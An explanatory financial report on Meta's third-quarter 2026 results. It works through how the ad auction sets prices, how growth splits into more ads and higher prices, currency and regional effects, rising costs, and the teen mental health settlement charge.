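# Meta's advertising business and revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026

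## How Meta sells advertising and reports the results

Meta Platforms, an American company, runs Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Most people use these apps for free, and Meta makes its money by selling advertisers space in them. Between July and September 2026 it took in $64.60 billion, of which $63.06 billion (about 98%) came from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

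On 21 October 2026, Meta reported that third-quarter revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier, while income from operations was 37% lower. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, described the core business as strong, and the company credited AI systems for content recommendation and ad ranking. Content recommendation chooses the posts and videos each person sees. Ad ranking predicts how each person will respond to each available ad and uses those predictions to choose which one to show.

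### The ad auction

An advertiser starts by telling Meta what it wants and what it will spend. The main settings, which Meta's *Bidding* covers for software developers, are a goal, a budget, a schedule and a bid strategy. The goal might be a link click or a purchase. Meta uses the word conversion for an action of this kind when it credits the action to an ad. (Crediting is not the same as causing, since some of the buyers would have bought anyway.)

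An advertiser can bid in one unit and be billed in another. In a sample order in Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, the advertiser bids on link clicks from people in the United States, valuing each at 150 cents, but Meta bills it for impressions. An impression is one showing of one ad to one person. Other advertisers pay by the click or by the conversion. Most ads go through an auction, although Meta's *Billing Events* also covers reserved and fixed-price buying. Meta's system sets most bids automatically, according to Jon Loomer (2025), an advertising practitioner.

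Each time Meta has a chance to show someone an ad, it runs an auction among the ads that could go to that person. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. WordStream (2022), an advertising-software company, quotes Meta's rule that the winner is "the ad with the highest total value." The formula for total value appears in an older Facebook handbook, *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*:

total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + user value

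The bid is what the advertiser would pay for the result it wants. The estimated action rate is the probability that showing the ad to this person will lead to that result. User value is the ad's value to the person seeing it, and depends on factors such as the ad's quality, the experience after a click and how often the person has already seen the ad. Marin Software, another vendor, adds that Meta considers whether people hide an ad.

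A bid is in dollars per result and an action rate is in results per impression, so multiplying them gives dollars per impression. This lets Meta compare an advertiser who wants purchases with one who only wants clicks. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes a similar method, which combines the bid, the bid strategy and the probability of the result into an "effective bid."

Imagine two shops that want to reach the same person (the numbers here are invented):

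| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for a purchase | $40 | $20 |
| Estimated action rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Bid × rate | 4 cents | 6 cents |
| User value | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Total value | 5 cents | 7 cents |

Shop B offers half as much for a purchase and still wins, because Meta predicts that B's ad is three times as likely to produce one. If shop A's ad had a user value of 4 cents, A would win by 8 cents to 7. A would also win if Meta wrongly put B's action rate at 0.1%, because B's total value would drop to 3 cents. The person would then see the ad they were less likely to act on.

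The evidence on what the winner pays is weaker. LeadEnforce, an advertising vendor, says the winner usually pays just enough to beat the runner-up. LeadEnforce isn't a great authority (its diagram of the auction adds the bid to the action rate instead of multiplying them), but a rule like this is common in auctions. Under this rule, shop B has to beat a total value of 5 cents and already has 1 cent of user value, so it pays a little over 4 cents for the impression. A thousand impressions would cost it about $40 and bring in three purchases, or about $13.33 per purchase. This is the cost per conversion, which is what an advertiser spends divided by the conversions credited to the spending.

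The same example shows why a higher price per ad can be good or bad for advertisers. Suppose Meta gets better at finding likely buyers, and the people who see each ad are now twice as likely to buy. Shop A's bid times its rate rises to 8 cents, so shop B has to pay about 8 cents per impression. That is double the old price, but B also gets twice as many purchases, so each one still costs $13.33. Suppose instead that the original numbers hold and a third shop joins with a $50 bid, an action rate of 0.1% and a user value of 1 cent. B's price rises to about 5 cents and its purchases stay the same, so each one costs $16.67. Meta would report a higher price per ad in both cases, but B's cost per purchase rises only when the new competitor joins.

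WordStream notes that advertising costs rise in the holiday season, when more advertisers are bidding. This is a good reason to compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier instead of the previous quarter.

### From one ad to a quarter's revenue

Add up all of these sales and the result is Meta's advertising revenue, which breaks down into two parts:

advertising revenue = impressions × average price per ad

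Advertising revenue equals the number of impressions times the average price per ad, because the average price is calculated by dividing revenue by impressions. In the third quarter, impressions rose 10% and the average price rose 14%. Together these imply revenue growth of 25.4% (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254), which matches the reported 26% after allowing for rounding. The calculation doesn't explain why impressions or the average price changed. The average also covers every country and every kind of ad, so it would fall if Meta showed a larger share of its ads in places where ads are cheaper, even if no advertiser paid less.

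The number of impressions depends on how many people use the apps, how long they stay and the ad load, which is how many ads Meta shows for a given amount of content. Meta reports daily active people (DAP), its estimate of how many people use at least one of its apps on a given day. Someone who opens both Instagram and WhatsApp counts once. DAP averaged 3.64 billion in the latest results, up 3% from a year earlier, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report. DAP doesn't measure how long people stay, so someone who glances at one message counts the same as someone who watches videos for three hours.

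Exchange rates affect revenue as well, since many advertisers pay in currencies other than the dollar. Meta therefore also reports growth in constant currency, converting this year's revenue at last year's exchange rates. In its release for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue growth of 28%, or 27% in constant currency.

### Profit and cash

Meta reports its results in two segments. Family of Apps contains Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and related services, and it earns all of the advertising revenue. Reality Labs contains virtual and augmented reality products, which are headsets, smart glasses and the software and content for them. In the second quarter, Family of Apps made an operating profit of $23.39 billion on revenue of $60.37 billion, while Reality Labs lost $4.62 billion on revenue of $431 million. Meta has no separate segment for AI.

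Operating margin is income from operations as a share of revenue, before interest and tax. For the third quarter, Meta (2026) reported operating income of $12.99 billion on revenue of $64.60 billion, a margin of 20%, down from 40% a year earlier. A $9.89 billion legal charge accounts for much of the fall. Net income is calculated after tax, and on its own it would wrongly suggest that Meta had a much better year for profit. Veiga reported that it more than tripled over the same period, from $2.71 billion to $9.86 billion, but only because the year-earlier quarter included a one-time tax charge of nearly $16 billion.

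Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, which is mostly spending on property and equipment such as data centers. Meta also subtracts principal payments on finance leases, which are another way to get equipment. In the second quarter, Meta generated $31.86 billion of cash from operations, spent $30.12 billion on property and equipment, and paid $0.96 billion in lease principal, which left $0.78 billion of free cash flow. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026) in the *Fortune* article *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

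Profit and free cash flow can differ because the same spending affects them at different times. When Meta buys servers, the cash leaves right away, but Meta deducts the cost from operating income gradually, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use them. Meta's depreciation and amortization in the second quarter came to $6.36 billion, about a fifth of what it spent on property and equipment. Legal settlements can reduce profit before the cash is paid. In the third quarter, Meta recorded the whole $9.89 billion charge for its August agreement with state attorneys general over teen mental health, although it will pay the states in installments over ten years.

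Free cash flow and constant-currency growth are not part of generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard American accounting rules. Meta warns that other companies may calculate such measures differently, so comparisons between companies need some care.

### Where the figures come from

Most of the evidence about the quarter comes from Meta itself, in its press release and analyst call of 21 October and its Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

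The release gives the main figures and a short statement from Zuckerberg. Meta's July release, which follows the same format, also includes the finance chief's forecasts, an income statement, a balance sheet, a cash flow statement and the results of each segment. The financial statements are unaudited.

On the call, executives speak and take questions from analysts. Zuckerberg and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, did this on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Figures for individual products tend to appear on these calls. In October, for example, Li told analysts that partnership ads, which businesses run with creators, had passed $15 billion in annual run rate, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* for the advertising news site PPC Land. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so this doesn't mean that Meta had collected $15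 billion from these ads. The segment table has only one line for all advertising, so an outsider can't use it to check a figure like Li's.

Meta details its legal cases, contracts and sources of growth in its Form 10-Q. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, identified several details in the filing that were missing from the earnings announcement. Meta named online commerce as the largest source of its advertising growth. It listed $454.52 billion of commitments that it can't cancel, most of them for AI infrastructure. It had also set aside an undisclosed amount for a $25 billion privacy penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on the day of the results. The release, the slides and the call had not mentioned New Mexico.

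### What "the core business is strong" could mean

Zuckerberg began his statement in the October release with the launch of Muse, a personal AI agent, and Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's first frontier model. He then said, "Our investments are paying off, the core business is strong ..." He did not define "core business," which is not a line in Meta's accounts.

The simplest measure of the strength of Meta's advertising business is advertising revenue, which makes up almost all of the company's sales and is published every quarter. By this measure, the business is strong if advertisers are spending more, regardless of how much Meta spends to achieve that.

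Someone who judges a business by its profit might look instead at the operating profit of Family of Apps, which Meta also reports publicly. This figure leaves out the losses at Reality Labs. It isn't quite the profit from advertising, because the segment has some other revenue ($1.01 billion in the second quarter) and includes the costs of all the apps.

Zuckerberg could also have meant the whole company excluding its new ventures. The July release gives this some support, because in it he credited AI with "accelerating our core business today" before turning to the next generation of products and new enterprise opportunities, as if they were separate. This may be the most natural meaning, but it is the hardest to measure. Reality Labs is easy to exclude because it has its own segment, but Muse doesn't have one. When Muse came up on the October call, Li said that Meta had no specific numbers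 to share about its cost structure.

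## Revenue, number of ads and price per ad

Measured by revenue alone, Meta's advertising business had a strong quarter. Meta reported total revenue of $64.601 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $51.242 billion a year earlier. Advertising revenue rose to $63.06 billion from $50.08 billion, the figure in BestMediaInfo's *Meta posts $51.24 bn revenue in Q3*. Ads accounted for $12.98 billion (97%) of the $13.36 billion increase in total revenue.

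The remaining $1.54 billion came from other sources, including headsets, smart glasses, subscriptions and the fees Meta charges businesses for some WhatsApp messages. This revenue grew by about 33%, faster than advertising, but it is too small to affect the total much.

The 10% rise in impressions and the 14% rise in price per ad imply revenue growth of 25.4%, while the dollar figures give 25.9%. Meta rounds both percentages to whole numbers, so the growth they imply could be anywhere from 24.3% (if impressions rose 9.5% and price 13.5%) to 26.5% (if they rose 10.5% and 14.5%).

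Higher prices contributed more to revenue growth than the increase in the number of ads. If Meta had shown 10% more ads at last year's prices, it would have earned about $5 billion more. If it had shown the same number of ads as last year and charged 14% more for each, it would have earned about $7 billion more. The remaining $1 billion or so of growth comes from charging the higher price on the extra ads, plus rounding.

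### Revenue per person

The apps had 3.64 billion daily active people, up 3% from the 3.54 billion that Meta (2025) reported for September 2025. Dividing advertising revenue by these numbers gives $17.32 per person for the quarter, up 22% from $14.15 a year earlier. This is about 19 cents a day, up from 15 cents.

These figures are rough because Meta averages DAP over the last month of each quarter, while the revenue covers all three months. DAP also includes people who only use WhatsApp, where Meta is still rolling out ads, so a daily Instagram user probably brings in much more than 19 cents.

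The same method can split the growth in impressions. If the number of ads rose 10% and the number of people rose 3%, then the average person saw about 7% more ads (1.10 ÷ 1.03 = 1.07). Doing this for both years gives the following:

| Growth from a year earlier | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active people | 8% | 3% |
| Ads per person | about 6% | about 7% |
| Average price per ad | 10% | 14% |
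| Advertising revenue | 26% | 26% |

Impressions grew 10% in 2026, down from 14% in 2025, because the number of people using Meta's apps grew more slowly. Ads per person grew at least as fast as before. Advertising revenue grew 26% in both years, but new users contributed much less to that growth in 2026, so Meta had to earn more from each existing user.

In the call transcript (Meta, 2026), Susan Li attributed the second quarter's growth in impressions to both longer visits and a higher ad load. Time spent on Instagram had grown by at least 10% and time spent on Facebook video by 9%. Ads per person rose about 11% in that quarter, so longer visits could account for most of the increase. That would be better for Meta than a higher ad load, because people who see more ads in the same amount of time may eventually leave.

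### The last five quarters

A single quarter can be unusual, so it helps to look at the year leading up to it. All percentages here compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue growth | Impressions | Price per ad | Daily active people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $51.24 billion | 26% | 14% | 10% | 3.54 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $59.89 billion | 24% | 18% | 6% | 3.58 billion |
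| Q1 2026 | $56.31 billion | 33% | 19% | 12% | 3.56 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $60.80 billion | 28% | 14% | 12% | 3.60 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $64.60 billion | 26% | 10% | 14% | 3.64 billion |

In the third quarter of 2025, ad impressions rose 14% and the price per ad rose 10%. In the third quarter of 2026, impressions rose 10% and the price per ad rose 14%. Revenue growth was the same in both quarters.

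The balance between the number of ads and their price shifted a lot between those two quarters. At the end of 2025, Meta was growing mainly by showing more ads, with impressions up 18% and the price up only 6%. Growth in impressions peaked at 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and then fell by about half in six months. Growth in ads per person also slowed, from about 14% in the first quarter to 11% in the second and 7% in the third. Slower user growth therefore explains the change in impression growth since the third quarter of 2025, but not the change since the start of 2026, because growth in DAP only fell from 4% to 3% over that period.

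The first-quarter figure for ads per person may be slightly too high. Meta (2026) attributed that quarter's small dip in DAP to internet disruptions in Iran and a restriction on WhatsApp in Russia. The people Meta lost probably saw few ads, so DAP fell without much effect on impressions. But this effect could hardly explain a drop from 14% to 7%.

Revenue growth also slowed during 2026, from 33% in the first quarter to 28% in the second and 26% in the third. The dollar increase over a year earlier changed less, from $14.0 billion in the first quarter to $13.3 billion in the second and $13.4 billion in the third. Percentage growth slowed mostly because the year-earlier revenue was larger each quarter. Revenue had also grown 26% in the third quarter of 2025, so it rose by about 59% over two years.

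### How much of the slowdown was currency

Exchange rates explain a large part of the slowdown. In the first quarter of 2026, a weaker dollar added $1.75 billion to Meta's revenue. Without that gain, revenue would have grown 29% instead of 33%. Meta (2026) put the effect in the second quarter at only $0.69 billion, or about one percentage point of growth.

In its July forecast, Meta assumed that exchange rates would reduce third-quarter revenue growth by about one percentage point. If they did, growth in constant currency was about 27%, the same as in the second quarter. Exchange rates would then account for about five of the seven points by which reported growth fell between the first quarter and the third.

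Exchange rates also distort the price per ad. They can't change how many ads Meta shows, so their whole effect on advertising revenue goes into the average price. Dividing constant-currency growth in advertising revenue by growth in impressions removes this effect:

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue growth, constant currency | 29% | 26% | 27% |
| Growth in impressions | 19% | 14% | 10% |
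| Price growth as reported | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Price growth, constant currency | about 8% | about 11% | about 15% |

Reported growth in price per ad barely changed over these three quarters, but growth excluding currency effects nearly doubled. The third-quarter estimate depends on Meta's July assumption about exchange rates. Even if exchange rates had no effect that quarter, price growth would be 14%, still well above the 8% at the start of the year.

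### Regions

The average price per ad rose 23% in the United States and Canada, compared with 14% worldwide, according to Rijo.

These two numbers can both be right even if prices rose quickly everywhere, because the worldwide average also depends on where Meta shows its ads. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, the worldwide price rose 10%, but according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, it rose 13% in the United States and Canada, 19% in Europe and 20% in what Meta calls Rest of World. Only Asia-Pacific was below the average, at 1%, and the number of ads grew fastest there, by 23%, compared with 8% in the United States and Canada. A growing share of Meta's ads therefore came from a region where ads are cheap, which held the average down.

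The effect can be strong enough that the average rises less than the price in any region. Imagine that Meta had only two regions (these numbers are invented):

| | Last year | This year | Price growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive region | 1 billion ads at 3 cents | 1 billion ads at 3.69 cents | 23% |
| Cheap region | 4 billion ads at 0.5 cents | 4.5 billion ads at 0.575 cents | 15% |
| Both together | 5 billion ads at 1 cent | 5.5 billion ads at 1.14 cents | 14% |

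In this example, every advertiser pays at least 15% more per ad, yet Meta would report an average increase of 14%. The total number of ads rises 10%, as it did in the real quarter. The real quarter may not have looked like the example in other ways, but the example shows why the worldwide figure is a poor guide to what a typical advertiser experienced. The 23% figure is more relevant to an American advertiser.

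### Who spent more

Online commerce led Meta's advertising growth, according to the quarterly filing that Rijo covered. Online shops can measure what their ads bring in better than most advertisers can. A car maker that advertises on Instagram may never learn whether an ad sold a car, but an online shop sees the orders arrive and can cut its budget the same day if its ads stop paying for themselves.

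So growth led by these advertisers is mildly encouraging for Meta. But shops might also spend more because people are buying more online generally, or because new competitors force them to bid higher to keep their customers. In the second case, the shops would get less for their money.

Li also told analysts that revenue from partnership ads had grown more than 97% in a year. Their annual run rate of $15 billion equals about $3.75 billion a quarter, or 6% of Meta's advertising revenue. A year earlier, quarterly revenue from these ads would have been about $1.9 billion, so they could account for roughly a seventh of the quarter's growth in advertising revenue. Their true contribution is probably smaller, since some businesses must have shifted spending from ordinary ads to partnership ads.

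### Why the price per ad rose

A higher average price per ad could come from better conversion rates, more demand from advertisers, slower growth in the supply of ads, a change in the mix of ads or a weaker dollar. These causes have very different implications for the health of the business. Better conversion rates benefit advertisers, for example, while a weaker dollar raises the average price in dollars even if a German shop pays the same amount in euros.

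Exchange rates are the easiest explanation to rule out. They raised the average price per ad in the first half of 2026, but by Meta's forecast they lowered it in the third quarter. They also can't explain much of the 23% rise in the United States and Canada, where most advertisers presumably pay in US dollars.

The effect of changes in the mix of ads is harder to assess. On the July call, Li said that growth in impressions from "lower-monetizing surfaces and regions" had partly offset the rise in price. A surface is a place where Meta shows ads, such as Instagram's feed or WhatsApp's Status page. Meta had just finished bringing ads to Threads, its text-based social network, in every country. New surfaces like this tend to add a lot of cheap ads at first. If Meta then adds fewer of them, impressions grow more slowly and the average price grows faster, even if advertisers pay the same price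 as before for the same ad. This fits the pattern since the start of 2026 quite well.

But a change in the mix of regions can't fully explain the faster price growth, because growth also sped up within a single region. In the United States and Canada, the price per ad rose 13% in the third quarter of 2025 and 23% in the third quarter of 2026. The mix of surfaces within the region could have changed too, but only a large change could explain the ten-point difference by itself.

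The supply of ads probably matters more than it appears from the headline figures. Many advertisers set a budget first and then see how many ads it buys. Suppose advertisers as a group spend 25% more than last year, regardless of what an ad costs. The average price then rises 5% if Meta shows 19% more ads, but 14% if it shows only 10% more. Total spending is the same in both cases, so the larger price increase doesn't require better ads.

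This is too simple, because real advertisers do respond to prices, but something like it seems to have happened in 2026. Growth in impressions fell from 19% to 10%, growth in price rose by a similar amount, and growth in total ad spending, excluding currency effects, stayed between 26% and about 29%. Three quarters of data is limited evidence, and a change in mix would produce the same pattern. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to treat faster price growth as a sign that Meta's ads suddenly got better.

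Slower growth in the supply of ads can help explain why the price rose faster than in previous quarters, but not why it rose at all. Meta was still selling 10% more ads than a year earlier, which would normally push the price down, so advertisers must have been willing to pay more for each ad.

That leaves demand and conversion rates, which people who follow the company don't always separate. When the price rose 10% in the third quarter of 2025, Li attributed the increase to higher demand from advertisers, according to AdExchanger's *Meta’s Q3 Was A Net Win Disguised As A Loss*. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, an analyst's note on the same results, attributed most of the increase to improved ad performance. These explanations don't really conflict, because advertisers want more ads when ads produce more sales.

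Demand can also rise for reasons unrelated to Meta. Li's explanation for the second quarter of 2026 included a stronger economy than a year earlier, better ad performance and currency, but she didn't say how much each contributed. Advertisers might also have moved money from television or other websites, or a wave of new businesses might have started bidding. The price alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes from an improvement in the ads.

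### What advertisers got for the higher price

As in the auction between the two shops, cost per conversion is what separates better ads from stronger competition. It depends on two things:

cost per conversion = price per impression ÷ conversions per impression

If both of these rise by 14%, the cost per conversion stays where it was.

Take a shop that bought 100,000 impressions last year for $1,000. They led to 50 purchases, so each purchase cost $20. This year the same number of impressions costs $1,140. What the shop pays for a purchase now depends on how much better the ads have become at producing one:

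| Change in purchases per impression | Purchases | Cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | $22.80 |
| Up 8% | 54 | $21.11 |
| Up 14% | 57 | $20.00 |
| Up 20% | 60 | $19.00 |

The result is the same if the shop keeps its $1,000 budget. It can now afford only about 87,700 impressions, an eighth fewer than before, but they still lead to 50 purchases because the conversion rate is 14% higher.

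Meta would report the same 14% price increase for every row of this table. In the first row, the shop has good reason to complain and may look for somewhere else to advertise. In the last row, it should probably spend more. A rising price per ad therefore doesn't prove that the advertising has improved, as some analysts assume, or that Meta is squeezing its customers, as some critics assume.

In the United States and Canada, conversions per impression would have to rise 23% to keep the cost of a conversion flat. If the 15.7% gain in conversions that Meta claimed for Facebook in July applied to all of Meta's ads, it would offset the worldwide price increase, but advertisers in the United States and Canada would still pay about 6% more per conversion.

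A higher cost per conversion isn't always bad for the advertiser. If the average order is worth 10% more than last year, a shop can pay 6% more to get one and still be better off. A lower cost may not mean extra sales, because Meta's count of conversions includes purchases that people would have made anyway. If Meta got better at showing ads to people who were about to buy, the cost per conversion would fall, but the shop might not sell anything extra.

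Meta's quarterly releases include the average price per ad but not the average cost per conversion. Its revenue figures therefore don't show whether advertisers paid more because their ads led to more conversions.

### Results against forecasts

In July, Meta forecast third-quarter revenue of $61–64 billion, or growth of 19% to 25%. Actual revenue was $64.60 billion, $0.6 billion above the top of that range and about 2% above the $63.34 billion analysts had expected. Meta's shares rose by as much as 7% after the results, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026), even though profit was almost 50% below what investors expected.

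Beating a company's own forecast is weaker evidence of strength than it sounds. Executives have an obvious reason to choose a range they can beat, and Meta has a record of landing near the top or above it:

| Quarter | Meta's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $56–59 billion | $59.89 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $58–61 billion | $60.80 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $61–64 billion | $64.60 billion |

Analysts seem to know this, since their third-quarter estimate was already in the upper part of Meta's range. Meta beat that estimate by a fairly modest 2%, which is a better measure of how much the quarter surprised people.

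Meta forecast revenue of $73–76 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, up 22% to 27% from $59.89 billion a year earlier. Growth at the midpoint would be 24%, continuing the slowdown from 33%, 28% and 26% in the previous three quarters. If revenue is again near the top of Meta's range, growth would be about the same as in the third quarter or slightly higher.

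## Costs, legal charges and profit margin

Meta took in more revenue than it had forecast for the third quarter, but its costs grew more than twice as fast as its revenue. Meta reported these totals:

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.24 billion | $64.60 billion | up 26% |
| Costs and expenses | $30.71 billion | $51.61 billion | up 68% |
| Income from operations | $20.54 billion | $12.99 billion | down 37% |
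| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | down 20 points |

Revenue rose by $13.36 billion and costs rose by $20.91 billion, so operating income fell by $7.55 billion.

The biggest new cost was the $9.89 billion charge for the August settlement over teen mental health. Without it, operating income would have been $22.88 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Teen-Safety Charge; Operating Income at $12.99 Billion* (2026). That would have been 11% more than a year earlier.

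### How much the charge explains

The margin fell from 40.1% to 20.1%. The charge equals 15.3% of the quarter's revenue, so the margin would have been 35.4% without it. The charge accounts for about 15 points of the fall, and other costs for nearly 5.

Five points is much less than 15, but it reflects a large increase in spending. Costs other than the charge rose 36% from a year earlier, from $30.71 billion to $41.72 billion. Meta spent an extra 82 cents on these costs for each extra dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, it spent 60 cents per dollar of total revenue. If Meta kept spending 82 cents of every additional dollar, its margin would gradually fall toward 18%, even if it lost no more court cases.

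### Which costs grew

Meta divides its costs into four lines. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta reported them as follows:

| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $8.49 billion | $11.33 billion | 33% |
| Research and development | $12.94 billion | $21.66 billion | 67% |
| Marketing and sales | $2.98 billion | $3.43 billion | 15% |
| General and administrative | $2.66 billion | $5.61 billion | 111% |
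| Total | $27.08 billion | $42.03 billion | 55% |

Research and development accounted for 58% of the increase in costs. General and administrative costs more than doubled, mostly because of $2.40 billion in legal charges. Marketing and sales costs grew only about half as fast as revenue, which is a good sign for the advertising business because it means Meta's growth didn't come from spending ever more on selling.

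On the July call, Susan Li attributed the growth in costs mainly to employee pay, infrastructure, legal costs and AI tokens bought from other companies. (AI companies usually charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text.) She said pay had grown because of technical hires, particularly in AI, and infrastructure costs because of depreciation, data center operations and rented cloud computing.

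Stock awards to employees cost $7.66 billion in the second quarter, up 58% from a year earlier. Depreciation and amortization rose 46% to $6.36 billion. Together they account for about a third of the growth in costs, and neither requires a cash payment in the same quarter.

杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, reported third-quarter gross profit of $51.23 billion. Subtracting this from revenue gives a cost of revenue of $13.37 billion, up 45% from a year earlier, after 33% growth in the second quarter. Cost of revenue is what Meta spends to deliver its services, including much of the cost of its data centers. All other costs, excluding the teen settlement charge, grew by about 32%.

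Depreciation will probably keep growing, because Meta has already bought much of the equipment that will cause it. The book value of Meta's property and equipment rose from $176.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $225.7 billion in June 2026. If Meta buys $20 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, depreciation on them adds $1 billion to its costs each quarter during that time, whether or not they help sell ads. Buying another $20 billion of servers in the next quarter would raise that to $2 billion a quarter.

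### Margins earlier in 2026

The margin had already fallen sharply before the third quarter:

| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 40% | 41% | 31% | 20% |
| Legal and severance charges removed below | none | none | $3.58 billion | $9.89 billion |
| Margin without those charges | 40% | 41% | 37% | 35% |

Meta reported that its costs grew 35% and its revenue grew 33% in the first quarter. Because the two rates were close, its margin hardly changed from a year earlier.

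The margin then fell by ten points in three months. The $2.40 billion of legal charges accounted for about four points of the drop, and $1.18 billion of severance for the roughly 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May accounted for another two. Other costs accounted for the remaining four. Li told analysts that without the legal charges and severance, operating income would have risen 9% from a year earlier instead of falling 8%.

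The bottom row of the table, which excludes the special charges, is a better guide to how the business is changing than the top row. The reported margin fell by half between the first quarter and the third. Without the special charges, it fell only from 41% to 35%, mostly in the second quarter, but there is no sign of a recovery yet.

Companies have an incentive to describe as many costs as possible as unusual, so adjusted figures like these deserve some suspicion. Meta paid the severance, for example, to reduce its future wage bill, and most of the laid-off employees were due to leave the headcount by the end of September. Excluding the severance but counting the savings from it makes Meta look more profitable than it was.

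### Family of Apps and Reality Labs

Family of Apps, the segment that earns the advertising revenue, made an operating profit of $17.12 billion in the third quarter, according to 杨. Reality Labs lost $4.13 billion. A year earlier, Family of Apps had made $24.97 billion and Reality Labs had lost $4.43 billion, according to investingLive's *Meta Q3 2025 results ($META)* (2025).

| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
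|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family of Apps operating profit | $24.97 billion | $26.90 billion | $23.39 billion | $17.12 billion |
| Family of Apps margin | 49% | 48% | 39% | 27% |
| Reality Labs operating loss | $4.43 billion | $4.03 billion | $4.62 billion | $4.13 billion |

Family of Apps must have borne all or nearly all of the $9.89 billion teen settlement charge. Reality Labs lost only $4.13 billion, on revenue of $443 million. If it had borne the full charge, its profit without the charge would have been almost $6 billion, which is impossible because that is far more than its revenue.

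Without the charge, Family of Apps would have had an operating profit of about $27.0 billion, up 8% from a year earlier, and a margin of 42%, down seven points. Meta's overall margin would have fallen by nearly five points. The overall decline would have been smaller because Reality Labs' losses shrank slightly while Meta's total revenue grew, reducing those losses from 8.6% of revenue to 6.4%.

Excluding the charge, costs at Family of Apps rose by 44%, from $25.8 billion to $37.2 billion, while costs at Reality Labs fell by about 7%. The increase therefore came from the core advertising business rather than the side projects, which complicates the claim that the core business is strong.

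The third-quarter pattern was in line with Meta's January forecast that Family of Apps would drive cost growth in 2026 and that losses at Reality Labs would stay near their 2025 level. Meta has no separate segment for AI, so Family of Apps costs, which rose 44%, include training models like Muse Wonder as well as running Facebook and Instagram, and outsiders can't tell how much was spent on each.

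### Why net income rose

Net income rose 264% because a $15.93 billion tax charge had reduced it a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

Meta had recorded some future tax savings as an asset. PPC Land reported that Meta wrote down the asset because the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, an American tax law passed in 2025, changed how much those savings were likely to be worth. The $15.93 billion write-down required no cash payment that quarter, but it counted as a tax expense, so the tax rate came to 87%.

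| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Income before tax | $21.66 billion | $13.00 billion |
| Income tax | $18.95 billion | $3.14 billion |
| Net income | $2.71 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Earnings per share | $1.05 | $3.83 |
| Earnings per share without the unusual charge | $7.25 | $7.40 |

Income before tax fell by 40%, so the rise in net income was purely a matter of tax.

Earnings per share would have been $7.25 in the third quarter of 2025 without the tax charge, according to Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025), and $7.40 a year later without the teen settlement charge, according to Gerut. This 2% increase is probably the fairest single measure of what shareholders got from the quarter, and it is far from both the 264% rise in net income and the 37% fall in operating income.

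Operating income excluding the settlement grew 11%, but items deducted or added after it in the accounts offset most of that gain. This was partly because interest and other income fell from about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to almost nothing a year later. Meta has been borrowing more, and its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Its tax rate excluding the unusual charges also rose, from about 14% to about 17%.

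The settlement seems to have brought Meta little tax relief. The gap between $7.40 and $3.83 a share comes to about $9.2 billion across all of Meta's shares, close to the full $9.89 billion. This would explain why Meta's tax rate for the quarter was 24%, above the 15% to 17% it forecast in July.

### The August settlement

Meta reached the agreement with 52 attorneys general from American states, territories and the District of Columbia. They had accused it of harming teenagers' mental health. The agreement doesn't settle the cases that Florida, New Mexico and the US Virgin Islands brought. The total could reach about $18.59 billion, which Rijo broke down using Meta's quarterly filing:

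| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fixed payments to the states, in yearly installments over ten years | about $12.7 billion |
| Conditional payments, decided state by state | about $5.3 billion |
| Privacy claims from 49 states and territories | about $500 million |
| The states' investigation and court costs | $75 million |

Meta owes the $5.3 billion only if two conditions are met in a given state. Gerut reported that the total depends on cooperation from TikTok and Google's YouTube, which compete with Instagram for teenagers' time. The exact total is also unclear, since Rijo found that the amounts in court filings add up to about $17.21 billion, $1.4 billion less than Meta's figure.

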